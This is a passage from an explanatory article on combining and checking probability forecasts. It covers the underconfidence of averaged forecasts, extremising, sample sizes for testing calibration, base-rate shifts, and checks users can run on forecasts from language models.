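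The average is underconfident even though neither service is. Its Brier score is still better, at 0.131 compared with 0.160 for each service alone. Correcting the average to the actual frequencies would lower the score further, to 0.118.

Ranjan and Gneiting (2010), in *Combining probability forecasts*, proved that any weighted average of distinct calibrated forecasts is uncalibrated and not sharp enough. For two forecasters and equal weights, the proof is short. Let p₁ and p₂ be the forecasts, m their average and y the outcome. Among all cases with the same forecast p₁, the average outcome is p₁, so y·p₁ has the same mean as p₁². The same holds for p₂. It follows that

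mean of (y − m)·m = ¼ × mean of (p₁ − p₂)²

The left side would be zero if the average were calibrated. It is positive whenever the forecasters sometimes disagree, so the average is underconfident. Outcomes tend to be higher than the average forecast when that forecast is high and lower when it is low. *A Kernel Score Perspective on Forecast Disagreement and the Linear Pool* (2024) derives a more general version, in which the underconfidence is also proportional to the expected disagreement.

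The same thing happens with forecasts of quantities. *Aggregating distribution forecasts from deep ensembles* (2022) gives the example of two normal distributions with means of 7 and 10 and standard deviations of 1. Averaging the distributions gives a standard deviation of 1.8. Averaging their quantiles instead keeps it at 1, and *Time-Varying Recalibration of Forecast Distributions* (2026) describes quantile averages as generally sharper. But according to the *Kernel Score* paper, quantile averages of calibrated forecasts are still underconfident when judged by the CRPS.

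*Combining Predictive Distributions* (Gneiting and Ranjan, 2011) points out that, in theory, it is best to combine the information behind the forecasts, not the forecasts themselves. This is rarely possible with human experts, because they may be unable to explain their intuitions or not allowed to share their data. It may be easier with language models, since a developer can give one model all the articles that several models read separately.

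### Extremising

*Extremising* moves an average forecast closer to 0 or 1. A common method raises the odds to a power greater than 1. In the storm example, the average forecast of 80% is equivalent to odds of 4 to 1. Squaring the odds gives 16 to 1, or 94%, the correct probability.

*Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (Baron, Mellers and colleagues, 2014) gives another reason for the adjustment besides separate information. Near the ends of the scale, random errors have more room in one direction than the other, so they push the average towards 50%. For example, forecasts of 0.22% and 4.3% are about equally far from 1% in log odds, but their average is 2.3%. If the true risk is 1%, the warehouse manager who relies on this average moves her stock needlessly. The median of many such forecasts avoids this problem, and arguably so does the average of their log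 odds.

The right power depends on how much separate information the forecasters have. If both storm services received the same signal, an average of 80% would already be correct, and squaring the odds would make it overconfident. *Principled extremizing of aggregated forecasts* objects that the power is an extra parameter someone has to choose. Ranjan and Gneiting fit a flexible curve to the averages, which amounts to recalibrating them on past outcomes.

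The average of overconfident forecasts needs less extremising, or none. Averaging tends to widen forecast distributions, which Gneiting and Ranjan think helps explain why averaging works so well on distributions that are too narrow. The average may even need to be made less extreme, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising. If five copies of an overconfident model all forecast 90% for events that happen 80% of the time, their average is also 90% and should be lowered.

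Extremising an average forecast by pushing it towards 0% or 100%, whichever is nearer, can be disastrous for rare events. Suppose floods happen on 2% of days, and two calibrated forecasters with independent evidence both forecast 10%. Each has found evidence that multiplies the odds of a flood by 5.4, so together they imply a probability of 38%. Extremising their average by squaring its odds gives 1.2% instead, and a manager who relies on that figure leaves her stock downstairs, where it could flood. The adjustment should move the average away from the base rate of 2%, not away from 50%.

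For the Australian weather forecasts, Trotta and colleagues found that adding AIFS to a weighted average of two physics-based forecasts made the average more accurate, even where AIFS was the less accurate model. But the three-model average was generally less sharp than the two-model one, and they suggest recalibrating it.

### How many outcomes a user needs

Suppose a model has made many forecasts of 1%, and a user wants to know whether the true rate is really 2%. She wants at most a 5% chance of rejecting the model if it is right, and an 80% chance of catching the error if the rate is 2%. With p₀ as the stated rate and p₁ as the true one, the number of independent forecasts she needs is about

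n = [(1.96·√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84·√(p₁(1 − p₁))) / (p₁ − p₀)]²

which comes to about 980. She should expect about 10 events if the model is right and 20 if the rate is 2%. If she rejects the model at 16 or more, she will be wrong about 4% of the time when it is right and will miss the error about 18% of the time when the rate is 2%.

About 290 forecasts of 1% are enough to detect that the events actually happen 3% of the time, and about 85 forecasts of 10% are enough to detect a true rate of 20%. Detecting a true rate of 0.2% when the forecasts are 0.1% takes about 9,900. Turtel and colleagues' whole test set would have been slightly too small to detect a true rate of 2%, even if their model had forecast 1% for every question.

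A record without floods is weaker evidence of low risk than it seems. If the true risk were 3%, the manager would still have a 5% chance of seeing no floods in 100 forecasts. To rule out a risk of 2% or more with 95% confidence, she needs 149 independent forecasts without a flood.

Those numbers are for independent outcomes. If questions come in groups of m that depend on a common event, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of r, the user needs 1 + (m − 1)r times as many questions. With groups of 20 and a correlation of only 0.1, the user needs about 2,800 questions instead of 980. Asking a model the same question five times adds no outcomes.

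### When the questions change

A model can be well calibrated on its test questions and badly wrong elsewhere. In the data that Turtel and colleagues used for training, 27% of questions resolved to "yes". Suppose someone uses such a model on questions of which only 2% do. If the evidence for and against the events looks the same as before, the correct odds are the model's odds multiplied by

(2/98) / (27/73) = 0.055

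| Model's forecast | 2% | 10% | 27% | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for the new base rate | 0.11% | 0.6% | 2% | 5% | 33% |

With uncorrected forecasts, the manager should act when the forecast is above 27% instead of 2%. If she kept her old threshold, she would sometimes spend $1,000 to avoid an expected loss of $56. Silva Filho and colleagues describe the same kind of shift in the other direction. If a classifier learned from equal numbers of positive and negative cases and the user now has four times as many positives as negatives, the user should predict positive above 20% instead of 50% to pick the more likely answer.

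This correction could make forecasts worse if the language model already gives rare events lower probabilities. For example, if it gives a coup in Switzerland a lower probability than a rate cut, its forecasts already include some or all of the new base rate, and applying the formula would count it twice. A user can check by comparing the model's average forecast on the new questions with the observed frequency. If both are about 2%, the formula would make the forecasts far too low.

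Recalibrating on recent outcomes helps forecasts adapt to change, but it is slow when events are rare. An event with a 2% risk each day happens an average of 0.6 times in 30 days. The Australian software can use such a short period because it combines all its grid points when it adjusts the probabilities, though neighbouring points share much of the same weather. Someone who forecasts political crises does not have that many similar cases to combine.

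### How people respond to overconfident forecasts

Little direct evidence exists on how people act on an overconfident model's probabilities. Xu and colleagues cite a preregistered study (the researchers published their plan in advance) in which an AI assistant improved people's forecasts even when it was instructed to be overconfident. The study didn't isolate the reason. The assistant's facts and arguments may have helped despite its probabilities, or people may have discounted its confidence.

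Better average accuracy doesn't show that people made better decisions at a particular threshold. Suppose the manager's own estimate of the flood risk is 5%, the model forecasts 0.5% and the truth is 3%. If she weights the two equally, her estimate is 2.75%, which is closer to the truth than either, and she moves her stock. If she gives the model more than two-thirds of the weight, her estimate falls below her 2% threshold and she leaves the stock in place. The harm depends heavily on how much she relies on the model.

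Xu and colleagues warn that fluent explanations can hide poor calibration, which could lead people to rely too much on a forecast. They add that if an agent has broad access to other software, a forecasting error can lead to an unnecessary order or alert. There may then be nobody to discount the forecast.

### Checks for users

A user with a record of past forecasts and outcomes should calculate several scores, including what it would have cost to act on the forecasts at her own threshold. For example, a manager might move her stock whenever the forecast chance of a flood is above 2%, because moving it costs $1,000 and a flood would otherwise cost her $50,000. She can count $1,000 for every day when the forecast was above 2% and $50,000 for every flood on the other days, then compare the total with the cost of always moving the stock or never moving it. Because one missed flood costs as much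 as 50 moves, she needs a long record before small differences are reliable.

She should also examine calibration near her threshold. If the threshold is 2%, forecasts between 0.5% and 5% matter much more than forecasts around 60%, so she needs bins much narrower than the usual ten. Writing the number of events beside each frequency helps, because 3% could mean 30 floods in 1,000 forecasts or one flood in 33 forecasts.

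The same check is useful within groups of cases. Moskvichev and Sejdinovic distinguish calibration over all cases from calibration within each group, and the first doesn't guarantee the second. If events forecast at 3% happen 1% of the time in summer and 5% in winter, the forecasts may be calibrated over the year, but the manager would move her stock needlessly all summer.

To see the direction of the errors, a user can subtract the observed frequency from the average forecast, separately for low, middle and high forecasts. The bold storm forecaster's errors would cancel out if they were averaged over the whole scale.

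A user can check whether a model's probabilities are consistent without knowing the outcomes. For example, they can ask for the probability that an event will happen and, separately, the probability that it won't, and see whether the two add up to 100%. Xu and colleagues report that models with inconsistent answers tend to have larger errors, but they caution that consistent forecasts can still be wrong.

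The manager can also ask the model the same question five times. If the answers range from 0.5% to 4%, her decision depends on which one she gets, so she should combine them before acting. If all five answers are 0.5%, she knows the model has little noise on this question, but the true risk could still be 3%.
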